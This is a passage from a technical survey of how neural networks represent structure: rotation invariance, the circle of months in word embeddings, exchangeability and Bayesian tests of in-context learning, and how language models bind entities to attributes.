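| Shift | 0 to 1.5 units | 1.5 to 3 units |
| Enlargement | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

A network with separate detectors for the angles it has seen would have none for new angles, but the transformer remained largely invariant in the new ranges. Enlarging the input barely hurt it, while large shifts hurt it most. A Deep Sets network of similar size did little better than guessing on the large shifts, although it also applies the same weights to every point.

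Together with the attention patterns, this is good evidence of a shared representation, in which the same few matrices handle all orientations. It is stronger evidence than the measurements on InceptionV1 or PET, though it comes from a much smaller network. There is no sign of shared computation. The network recalculates its attention scores for each rotated copy, even though they come out nearly the same.

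Santos-Escriche and colleagues found a similar pattern in the equivariant task of predicting which way a surface faces at each point. The attention patterns again stayed nearly constant when the shape rotated, while the values averaged by attention seemed to rotate with it.

### Why the months form a circle

Language models often represent the months as points on a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to a symmetry in the training text. Its theory is about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs such as word2vec learn for each word from how often it occurs near other words.

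Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. Earlier work found that such programs approximately reproduce the strongest patterns in the matrix

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

An entry is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often.

In Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January and March have about the same value as June and August. To see what follows, suppose the entry is 0.6 for a month with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring months, 0.4 for months two apart, and so on down to 0 for months six apart. The row for January is then

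0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5

The row for February is the same list moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping around to the front. A matrix built like this is called circulant.

The strongest patterns of a matrix are its eigenvectors, lists of numbers that multiplication by the matrix only rescales. For a circulant matrix these are waves around the circle, whatever the entries are. Take the wave with one cycle per year, cos(30° · m), where *m* is 0 for January and 11 for December. Multiplying it by the January row gives

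0.6 + 2(0.5 · 0.87 + 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0 − 0.2 · 0.5 − 0.1 · 0.87) − 0 = 1.49

The wave's value for January is 1, so the matrix has multiplied it by 1.49. Every other row multiplies its month's value by the same factor, and the matching sine wave has this factor too. The factor is 0.2 for waves with three cycles per year, 0.11 for five, and zero for two, four or six. A constant pattern has the factor 3.6, but it moves all the months together, so subtracting their average position removes it.

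The two main coordinates of a month are therefore

0.50 · (cos(30° · m), sin(30° · m))

which puts January at (0.50, 0), February at (0.43, 0.25), April at (0, 0.50) and July at (−0.50, 0). These points lie on a circle in calendar order, and the circle accounts for 83% of the variation among the months. In real text the entries fall off roughly exponentially with the interval, and a wave with two cycles bends the circle into the shape of a saddle.

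The months are less interchangeable than the people in the smokers model. We can move every month forward by the same amount without changing the matrix, but we can't reorder them freely. If we could, all pairs of different months would have the same entry, so every wave would have the same factor and the months would all be equally far apart, with no calendar order.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle of months in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The main exception in the Wikipedia embeddings was "May", which is also a common verb. In the language model, "May" moved into place when the prompt made clear that it meant the month. The theory also correctly predicts that years, which don't repeat, form an open curve. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years are unlike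 the others.

### How the circle survives without its data

The circle survives even when information about how often months occur together is removed. Karkada and colleagues replaced the entries for pairs of months with zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months on a circle in the right order. The similarities between the month embeddings also closely matched the original entries.

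Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". January and February are associated with such words in similar ways, so they get similar embeddings. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

To explain this, Karkada and colleagues assume a latent variable *t*, the time of year a text is about. Each word *i* has a time tᵢ at which it is most common, and words occur independently once we know *t*. Averaging over the year, which has length *T*, gives

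P(i, j) = (1/T) ∫ P(i | t) P(j | t) dt

Suppose every seasonal word is 80% more common than average at its peak and 80% less common half a year later, changing smoothly in between. The integral then gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + 0.32 cos(2π(tᵢ − tⱼ)/T))

Two words that peak at the same time of year occur together 32% more often than chance, and words whose peaks are half a year apart occur together 32% less often than chance. How often two words occur together depends only on the interval between their peaks, so the symmetry follows from the latent variable.

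The strength of the yearly wave grows with the number of words that share it. With a thousand seasonal words spread evenly over the year, its factor is about 160. Deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months can change this factor by at most about 2, so the wave changes little. The embeddings' limited size also matters because it forces them to keep strong patterns and drop weak ones. Embeddings with as many dimensions as there are words could also reproduce the deleted entries.

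The integral has the same form as the one in de Finetti's theorem. Two words from a text are like two tosses of a coin, with the time of year *t* in place of the coin's hidden θ. They are independent only once we know *t*. De Finetti starts from exchangeable data and proves that a hidden variable exists, whereas Karkada and colleagues assume the hidden variable and derive the pattern in the data. The circle represents the time of year associated with each word, rather than *t*, which varies from text to text.

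The circle is a shared representation because all twelve months and many other seasonal words use the same two directions, but each word still has its own stored embedding. The circle would also let a later layer share weights. Rotating its plane by 90° moves every month forward by three, so one small set of weights could add three months to any date. Karkada and colleagues cite other studies in which language models use such structure for arithmetic. Their own theory explains how the circle forms in word embeddings, where it would form even if nothing used it.

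## Testing whether language models treat examples as exchangeable

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Given a few English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next word. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues explained in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. On their account, the examples are evidence about a hidden concept, such as "translate into French", and the model's next prediction averages over the concepts that fit the examples.

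Xie and colleagues relied on a particular statistical model of how text arises. De Finetti's theorem gives a more general argument, because it only requires the examples to be exchangeable. The theorem also makes the Bayesian account easier to test, by shuffling the examples in a prompt and checking whether the model's predictions change.

### The argument from exchangeability

The argument has four steps:

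1. A language model gives a probability for every possible next item, given the items so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence.
2. The probability of a sequence stays the same when we reorder its items.
3. By de Finetti's theorem, the sequence probabilities are then a mixture over a hidden variable θ.
4. Dividing the probability of the first n + 1 items by the probability of the first *n* gives

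P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ P(xₙ₊₁ | θ) p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) dθ

The right-hand side is a Bayesian prediction, which updates the probabilities of the possible values of θ and averages their predictions. Only the claim about reordering depends on the model, and the rest is mathematics. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) call a transformer "in-context exchangeable" if the claim holds for the infinite sequence that its own predictions define. This is a property of the transformer's behaviour, and the three programs for Pólya's urn showed that a system can predict exactly like a Bayesian without storing θ.

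A model can ignore the order of past examples and still fail to be exchangeable. Suppose it gives the first ball a 50% chance of being red, and the second a 90% chance after a red and a 50% chance after a blue. Order can't affect the second prediction, because only one ball came before it. Yet red-blue has probability 0.5 · 0.1 = 5%, and blue-red has probability 0.5 · 0.5 = 25%. Exchangeability requires these to be equal, so the model also has to update by the right amount after each ball.

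If each training sequence is generated by drawing a θ and then drawing items from it, Bayesian predictions have the lowest expected loss. A perfectly trained network would therefore be exchangeable. Real networks are only approximately exchangeable, according to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026).

Ordinary text is a harder case because its words are not exchangeable. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) applies the argument to larger units, such as whole documents or question-answer pairs. Reordering these units can leave the meaning unchanged, even though reordering the words inside them would not.

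### Looking for the hidden variable

Topics depend much less on word order than grammar does. In *Deep de Finetti* (2023), Zhang, McCoy and colleagues therefore looked for a document's mixture of topics inside language models. They first generated 10,000 artificial documents of 100 words each with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard topic model. Each of the five topics was a probability distribution over 1,000 words, and each document had its own mixture of topics. Word order carried no information, so the data met the theorem's assumption of exchangeability exactly.

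Zhang and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next word and then froze its weights. They also trained a small version of BERT, which fills in hidden words. They then used a linear probe to estimate each document's topic mixture from each model's activations. The table gives the share of documents for which the probe identified the largest topic.

| Method | Uneven mixtures | More even mixtures |
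|---|---|---|
| Next-word transformer | 82.8% | 70.5% |
| Small BERT | 83.6% | 46.6% |
| LDA itself | 87.0% | 79.6% |
| Word weights trained directly on the topics | 85.8% | 79.4% |

The transformer came fairly close to LDA. In a control experiment, a probe worked well only on documents from the topic model that the transformer had learned from, so the probe's success depended partly on what the transformer had learned.

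The last row makes the result less impressive, because its method uses no language model and only adds up a learned list of numbers for each word. That is enough because the word counts contain all the document's information about its topics. The probe therefore shows that the transformer's activations preserve the relevant information, but not that the transformer computes a Bayesian posterior. Zhang and colleagues found similar information in GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT for natural text, where they had to use LDA's estimates as the target because the true topics are unknown.

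Ye and Namkoong use a method that needs only a model's outputs. They sample many continuations of a sequence from the model and calculate a statistic, such as the average, for each one. If the model is exchangeable, the spread of this statistic across continuations shows the model's uncertainty about θ.

This uncertainty shows up in long continuations but not in a single prediction. After three reds from Pólya's urn, the chance of another red is 80%, the same as for a coin known to land red 80% of the time. Long continuations for the coin would all be about 80% red, whereas the share of reds from the urn would vary widely, and about 6% of its continuations would be mostly blue.

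Ye and Namkoong call their central observation tautological because it follows from de Finetti's work. Their experiments compare three ways to make a transformer exchangeable: training on reordered sequences, adding a penalty for order sensitivity, and changing which items each position can attend to. Changing the attention pattern worked best, giving much better estimates of the posterior with 41 times fewer parameters.

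*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) used the same idea to recover the prior and posterior implied by small trained transformers. One was trained on flips of coins with uniformly distributed biases. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, its continuations closely matched the exact posterior, whose average is 18% ones.

Other transformers were trained on only a limited number of tasks. When all the training data for a regression problem came from eight rules, the implied prior was concentrated on those rules. With more rules, the implied posterior moved towards that of a predictor that allows every possible rule. With 32 rules, the transformer first approximated this general predictor and later specialised in the rules in its training data. The method can help distinguish a general solution from a list of memorised cases, even without access to the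 weights.

The method is less reliable on unfamiliar prompts. For the regression problem with eight rules, the posterior it recovered on such a prompt matched neither the general predictor nor the memorised rules. Either the transformer followed some other pattern, or its continuations were not exchangeable enough for the method to work. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell which, and they don't know whether the method works on large language models.

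### The martingale test

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) looked for testable consequences of exchangeability. The main one is the martingale property, under which the expected future prediction equals the present one.

For example, the urn gives red a probability of 4/5 after three reds. If we draw once more without looking, the ball is red with probability 4/5, which would raise the next prediction to 5/6. It is blue with probability 1/5, which would lower the next prediction to 4/6. On average we get

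4/5 · 5/6 + 1/5 · 4/6 = 4/5

so imagining another draw doesn't change the prediction. Now suppose a language model also starts at 80%, but moves to 90% after generating a red and to 70% after generating a blue. The average is 0.8 · 90% + 0.2 · 70% = 86%. The model has become more confident of red by reading its own guesses. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination".

They illustrate the practical danger with a drug trial of 100 patients in which only the first 50 results are known. A company asks a language model to fill in the rest, one patient after another, and uses the completed data to decide whether to continue the trial. If the martingale property fails, the model can give patients 51 and 100 different chances of recovery on average, although it has the same information about both.

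Their first experiment used coins that land heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. In the main comparison, each model saw 50 tosses and generated more. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Violations were more common over 100 tosses. The study also tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of GPT-3.

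In a second experiment, the models continued a list of 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property within 50 further numbers. In a third experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given sentences stating whether each patient had a symptom and a disease, and both deviated from the Bayesian range.

Falck and colleagues also checked whether a model's uncertainty about the coin shrinks at the right rate as the number of tosses grows. The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when there were few tosses. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

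Failures over long continuations are weaker evidence than failures over short ones because, as Falck and colleagues point out, even rare errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so at least once over 25 steps and a 63% chance over 100. A model could therefore be nearly Bayesian at each step and still drift. This explains the failures with normally distributed numbers less easily, because most models failed there over a fairly short continuation.

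Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question repeatedly, with all earlier answers in context. In their example with Llama, the average probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

The martingale property requires more than a stable average. If a model picks A or B at random and then alternates between them, the probability of A at each position, averaged over many runs, is always 50%. But after an A, the next answer has no chance of being A, and the one after that is certain to be A. Kim and colleagues therefore also measured drift separately for different histories. This drift fell when they started the prompt with independently generated answers, and fell further when they fine-tuned the models to make early predictions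 match later ones.

The repeated-answer prompt caused some of the trouble. On a set of common-sense questions, the Llama model was 78% accurate when asked normally, 50% when it answered repeatedly from scratch, and 78% when it was given five starting answers. Reducing the drift also did not always make the probabilities more accurate.

### Reordering the examples

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests on transformers trained to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. The prompt lists earlier choices and rewards. If the size of the noise in the rewards is known, a Bayesian needs only the number of plays and the total reward for each machine.

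Chen and colleagues changed the prompts in two ways that preserve these numbers. They sorted the plays by reward, and replaced the rewards with others that have the same average for each machine (for example, 1 and 5 instead of 2 and 4). Both changes shifted the transformers' choices systematically in every test. Two versions that could also predict rewards failed the martingale test in all but two of the settings.

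They then built a transformer that could not use the order of the examples. Sorting the examples no longer had any effect, but the model still failed the replacement and martingale tests. Built-in symmetry over the examples is therefore not enough to make a network Bayesian, because the network also has to extract the right summary from them and update by the right amount.

Each sorting or replacement test uses 5,000 simulated problems, and each martingale test uses 5,000 continuations of a single prompt. Samples this large can reveal very small differences, so the tiny *p*-values don't show that the errors matter much. In one task, a transformer that failed both tests earned almost as much as Thompson sampling, a standard Bayesian method. Sorted rewards also differ greatly from a typical training sequence.

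A model's predictions should depend on the order of its examples when that order carries information. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tests models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychological experiments, using 50 random orders of the earlier trials for each prediction. In one experiment, 768 participants picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of earlier trials carried no information. Reordering the trials hardly changed the models' predictions. In another, people chose between payments at different times, and the predictions did depend on the order of the trials, because each offer depended on the previous answer.

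Baker and colleagues' definition has a weaker version for data with some order. A transformer is in-context 1-Markov exchangeable if its predictions depend only on the first item and the number of each kind of step, as in the earlier example of rainy and dry days. The hidden variable is then a table of transition probabilities. The *k*-Markov version allows each item to depend on the previous *k*.

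Baker and colleagues use these definitions to work out which prompts steer small transformers towards a chosen kind of output. Their experiments use only two symbols and look back at most one step. Applying even the 1-Markov version to individual words would be difficult, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the hidden table would have 2.5 billion entries and still wouldn't capture grammar that spans several words.

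### Position information and averaging over orders

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable but argue that this may matter little. They first ask where the order sensitivity comes from.

Restarting Qwen2.5-7B's position numbers at every example, without changing its weights or the text, reduced the effect of order in a Bayesian prediction task, measured as a variance, by a factor of 21. The average loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. In a second task, where the first example had a special role, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660. Position information breaks the symmetry between examples, but the model needs it when order matters.

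Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers on coin tosses with different ways of encoding position. Without any position encoding, reordering the tosses had no effect beyond rounding error. They conclude that the encoding, not the architecture, causes the order sensitivity. That goes a little too far for most language models. The small transformers without an encoding combined all positions symmetrically, but most language models use one-way attention, which also breaks this symmetry.

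One remedy is to run the model on several orders and average its predictions. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) also reorders the context when using a model, without retraining it. Averaging over all orders makes the prediction independent of the order in which the examples arrived. Chlon and colleagues prove what this gains. Let *b* be the correct Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction for order *g*, and q̄ its average over orders. Then

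average of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

where KL(b ‖ q) is the extra loss from predicting *q* instead of *b*, and *J*, which is never negative, is the cost of using one arbitrary order.

Averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the examples corrects inconsistency between orders, but not an error that all the orders share. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 60% with one order of the tosses and 80% with the other, for an average of 70%. If the correct probability is 70%, averaging removes the whole extra loss of 0.036 bits. If it is 90%, averaging only reduces the extra loss from 0.190 to 0.168 bits.

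In Chlon and colleagues' experiments, the total extra loss was often small. After 256 binary examples, it was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. For comparison, predicting 58% heads for a fair coin adds about 0.02 bits of loss. The two models' figures include a small adjustment that keeps probabilities from getting close to zero.

Accuracy after 256 examples doesn't show that a model is Bayesian, because using the observed share of heads works almost as well as a Bayesian rule. The two methods differ more with few examples. After four tosses, the smaller model's averaged predictions were clearly closer to a Bayesian rule than to the observed share. This is a weak test, because the observed share gives tails zero probability after four heads.

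How much order matters also varies between models and tasks. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,200 exam questions, each with eight worked examples in 16 orders. The probability of the correct answer typically varied by 1.6 percentage points across orders, and averaging the predictions over the orders had no clear effect on accuracy. Of the 359 questions that the averaged predictions got wrong, the model got 319 wrong in every order. When the prompt contained separate pieces of evidence for answering a factual question, averaging over their order reduced loss per token about ten times as much for Qwen2.5-7B as for Llama-3.1-8B. None of these experiments used the leading models of 2026, which may behave differently.

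In one of their experiments, a linear probe could read the number of ones and the length of the sequence almost perfectly from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. To test whether the model uses this information, they took pairs of prompts with different counts and copied a small learned part of the activations from one run into the other. In one layer, this restored 88% of the difference in the model's output, while copying random parts of the same size restored nothing.

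This is stronger evidence of a shared representation than the topic probes provide, because changing the activations changed the predictions. The same few directions encoded the count across many prompts. But the experiment doesn't show that the model represents a posterior over θ, because a network that stored only *k* and *n* and applied the urn's formula would pass the same test.

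## How language models keep the objects in a text apart

Suppose a text contains the sentences "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". A relational template covers both with one pattern, "*x* lives in the capital city of *y*". To answer "Which city does Bob live in?", a language model has to connect Bob with Thailand, not France. It could use one mechanism for everybody, with interchangeable labels in place of *x* and *y*, or handle Alice, Bob and every other name separately. Training stores many facts in a model's weights, but the facts in this text are new to the model, so the connection must be in its activations.

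### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, argued that models attach an abstract label, called a binding ID, to each person and to the matching country. Alice and France get label 0, and Bob and Thailand get label 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's label.

Feng and Steinhardt tested two predictions of this idea, mainly on LLaMA-30b. One is factorizability, meaning that the activations at a country contain only the country and its label. They ran the model on another text and copied the activations at its first country over those at "France", leaving everything else unchanged. If Carol lives in the capital of Japan in the other text, the model should then place Alice in Tokyo and still place Bob in Bangkok. The model's answers followed this pattern. If the activations at "Japan" had contained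 Carol's name instead of a label, the model could not have matched them to Alice.

The other prediction is position independence. A transformer encodes a token's position separately from the word, so researchers can change the position and keep the word. Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the positions of the two people past each other until they had traded places. The model's answers hardly changed, whereas a model that matched people to countries by position would have swapped them. Moving the countries had only a small effect. A country became somewhat more probable as an answer as its position moved later, whichever person it belonged to.

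The labels themselves seem to be vectors that the model adds to its representation of a word:

activation at "Bob" = f(Bob) + b(1)

If so, the difference between two labels, b(1) − b(0), should be about the same in every text. Feng and Steinhardt estimated it from 500 samples, separately for people and for countries. Adding the difference to the model's representation of the first country and subtracting it from that of the second swaps their labels but not the countries. The table shows how often the model then gave the answer that was correct in the original text, after a correction for its preference for later countries.

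| Labels swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping the labels among the people and also among the countries makes the pairs match again and restores the original answers. The answers depend on whether two labels match, regardless of which labels they are. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher.

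The labels also worked across tasks. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt removed the labels, which reduced accuracy to about chance, and then added label differences from other tasks. Differences from a task about coloured shapes restored accuracy to 71%, while those from a task with short biographies restored it to only 47%. Differences from the original task gave 88%, and random directions gave 31%. The mechanism appeared in all sufficiently large models of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the interventions worked better in larger models. For one question-answering task, however, Feng and Steinhardt found a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

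### Labels that follow the order of the text

In these texts the first pair always has label 0 and the second label 1, so a label could just record the order of mention. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in the activations that records this order. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven boxes and their contents, then asked about one box. In the middle layers, the activations at the box named in the question lined up in the order the boxes had appeared.

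Moving an activation along this direction changes the answer. In one test, seven boxes held coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, in that order, and the researchers asked what was in the first box. As they increased the shift in six equal steps, the model's answers were stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. Map appears twice and coat is missing because each place in the order covers a range along the direction, and two steps can land in the same range.

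The direction tracks order rather than token position. Filler words at the start of a text shift the position of every later token, but Dai and colleagues found almost no correlation between the filler's length and the value along this direction. The pattern also persisted when a text mentioned boxes and objects without putting the objects in the boxes. The direction therefore represents order in general, and the model uses it for binding.

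When a text contains several facts about each person, a model needs more than one index to keep them apart. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts that give, for example, each person's birthplace and current home. They found a grid in the activations of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, with people ordered along one direction and relations along another. When they moved an answer word's activation across this grid, the model was most likely to choose that word if the activation lay in the cell for the person and relation in the question. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

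*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* shows how a two-layer transformer trained on a similar artificial task can use such a grid. At each fact, the first layer stores the answer and, separately, an address that is roughly the sum of a vector for the entity and a vector for the relation. The second layer compares the question with these addresses and retrieves the answer stored with the one that matches.

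### Retrieving by place, name and pointer

Most of the early evidence came from very short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to twenty facts and found that models do not rely on order alone. Their method compares two texts, here shortened to four facts:

| Place | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
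| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They ran a model on both texts. Then they copied its state from the second run into the first, at the last token, just before the model retrieves the answer. If this state encodes "the second fact", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes the name Ann, the answer should be "ale", which Ann loves in the first text. If it encodes a pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

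All three happened. With twenty facts, place almost entirely determined the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, place explained only about 20% of answers, and names and pointers had more influence. Many of the other answers there came from facts near the copied place, as if the model's information about place were only approximate.

The model sometimes needs a pointer because the name is no help. Attention is one-way, so the activations at "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" can't include anything about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore needs another way to get from "tea" back to "Tim". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also checked that the pointer was not just the finished answer. They changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text did not mention. Copying the state at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later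 did.

The researchers combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the probability of each possible answer. For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. Predictions based on place alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every answer the same probability. The researchers found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. As they added filler text between the facts, the influence of names declined. With 10,000 tokens of filler, information about place almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first fact.

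### Addresses that work in other texts

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied how a question picks out a fact. Zhou gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", then compared their states just before answering a question about Alice and one about Bob. The hypothesis is that the state is a sum of two parts, apart from a small error:

state = c + aₚ

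Here *c* depends on the text, and the address aₚ depends only on the place *p* of the relevant fact. Switching from the first fact to the second therefore adds a₂ − a₁, whoever the people are. If the text lists the two facts in reverse order, switching between the same two people adds a₁ − a₂ instead.

Zhou tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Across the three models, it averaged 0.88 to 0.93 with new names and was between −0.82 and −0.93 with the facts reversed.

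Each address is based on a fact's position in the text rather than a name's. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. In texts like this, the model's state after a question was closer to the address for the fact's position than to the address for the name's position in at least 96% of cases.

In the main experiment, Zhou moved addresses between texts. Zhou averaged the change in the model's state from one place to another over many texts, then added this average once to the state after a question about a new text with four facts. For example, if the new text begins with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth, adding a₂ − a₁, the average change from the first place to the second, to the state after a question about Petra should make the model answer "amaranth". In another test, Zhou replaced the whole state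 with the state from a different text, taken after a question about a fact in a different place. If the state is an address, the model should answer with whatever is at that place in its own text.

| State before answering | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged change added | 84% | 54% | 36% |
| Random direction added | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| State from another text, different fact | 81% | 72% | 51% |
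| State from another text, same fact as the question | 2% | 14% | 6% |
| The text's own state for the intended fact | 97% | 96% | 92% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the answer for the intended fact. The last row is a practical upper limit, because it uses the state the model produces for that fact. In Llama, even this state did not always produce the intended answer, and the averaged change had well under half as much effect.

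A change calibrated on what people eat also worked for what they own, where they travelled and three other relations. After Zhou adjusted its length, it performed within five percentage points of a change calibrated on the relation being tested. Directions computed from the questions without the facts never selected the intended answer, so the address arises only when the model combines the question with the text.

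Later in the network, the answer replaces the address in the model's state. In one Gemma run, Zhou copied a state from a text whose answer was "baked trout" into a text whose second dish was pear tart. When the state was copied at block 22, the model followed the address and answered "pear tart". When it was copied at block 33, the model answered "baked apple crumble", combining the first word of "baked trout" with the first dish in the receiving text.

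### Crowded addresses

The addresses for later facts lie closer together. In lists of eight facts, the distance between the last two addresses was 44% of the distance between the first two in Qwen, 25% in Llama and 13% in Gemma. Removing later facts from a list hardly changed the directions of the earlier addresses, so the model seems to set each fact's address when it reads that fact.

Zhou uses a simple model to explain why crowding matters. In the model, random noise shifts the state, and the network reads the fact at the nearest address. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and there is one other address, the network reads the wrong fact about 2% of the time when that address is 4 units away and 31% of the time when it is 1 unit away. In the experiments, the distance to the nearest address explained most of the variation in how well the averaged changes worked. In Qwen, the average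 success of these changes fell from 76% with four facts to 34% with eight, and they worked best for the first fact.

Crowding does not necessarily make the model's answers wrong. Copying in a text's own state for the intended fact still worked well in the longer lists. Unlike an average over texts with different names, that state may also contain the name or a pointer.

### How closely the labels resemble logical variables

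If a model treated the people in a text like the variables of a template, its answers would have two symmetries. Renaming the people would change only the names in the answers, and reordering the facts would not change the answers at all.

Labels based on order fit the first symmetry well because they don't depend on names. The same small set of directions works for new people, several relations and new texts, so it is a shared representation in a fairly strong sense. Matching labels also serve the same function as a repeated letter in a template.

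Reordering the facts gives each one a different address. Later addresses are harder to tell apart, so reordering can affect how reliably a model retrieves a fact. Retrieval by name can work the same way wherever a fact appears, so it is better suited to facts whose order doesn't matter. Models combine these mechanisms, which makes them more flexible than if they used order alone, but the balance between the mechanisms still depends on where a fact appears.

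Labels match only to a degree, unlike a repeated letter. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs of words labels that were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between the two. Dai and colleagues found that relations with similar meanings had similar positions in the grid of people and relations, so those labels carry some content. The grid also shifted between topics, and a grid learned from one topic often fitted another poorly until they corrected the shift. Some improvement was to be expected, because they estimated a separate correction for each cell.

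A model can also use different components for the same job. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of placing an object in a box: an initial description, such as "the peach is in Box 1", and a later instruction, such as "Put the watch into Box 1". In CodeLlama 13B, mostly different attention heads attached the object to the box in the two cases. But both sets of heads did much the same job, and the model passed on the object's place in the order through equivalent directions, so the two cases shared the same labels.

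Tang and colleagues found that when an object is removed from a box, the models attach a tag to the object that suppresses it as an answer for every box, rather than only for the one it was removed from. They predicted errors from this mechanism and confirmed them in the models' answers. A template would treat "the jar is no longer in Box 2" as a statement about both the jar and the box, but the tag concerns only the jar.

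### How training produces shared labels

Training can also find solutions other than abstract labels. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on patterns of arbitrary tokens. After an example such as "dog cat cat", which has the pattern ABB, the network had to complete "sun pen" with "pen". After an ABA example such as "dog cat dog", it had to complete it with "sun".

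One test for an abstract representation of the roles A and B is to change the activations at the third token by the average difference between the two roles. If the network's answer switches to the one for the other pattern, the network represents the role independently of the tokens. The answer switched in 98% of cases when every token could appear in either role during training. When each token appeared in only one role, the answer almost never switched, even though the network's accuracy on ordinary test questions was still close to perfect.

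The variety of the training data also mattered. With two patterns and a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the change initially worked in 5% of cases, but with ten patterns it worked in 95%. Training the two-pattern networks for much longer eventually produced abstract roles too. The architecture mattered much less, since networks without attention developed the same signs of abstract roles. A task that paired entities with attributes gave similar results. Models seem to learn interchangeable roles when memorising individual tokens is a poor strategy for their training data.

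Zhou's tests on successive versions of OLMo 2 7B suggest a similar change in ordinary language training. After 5 billion tokens, the model could answer almost none of the questions, and its state depended on the person named in the question rather than the order of the facts. By 42 billion tokens, its state depended on the order instead, although the model still answered only half of the questions correctly.

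### What interventions add to probes

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested whether Qwen3-32B uses everything that a probe can read from its activations. When a text describes several characters in turn, a probe can read a character's trait from the activations on both that character's description and the next one's. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", for example, the activations on the words about Bob also encode that Alice is tall.

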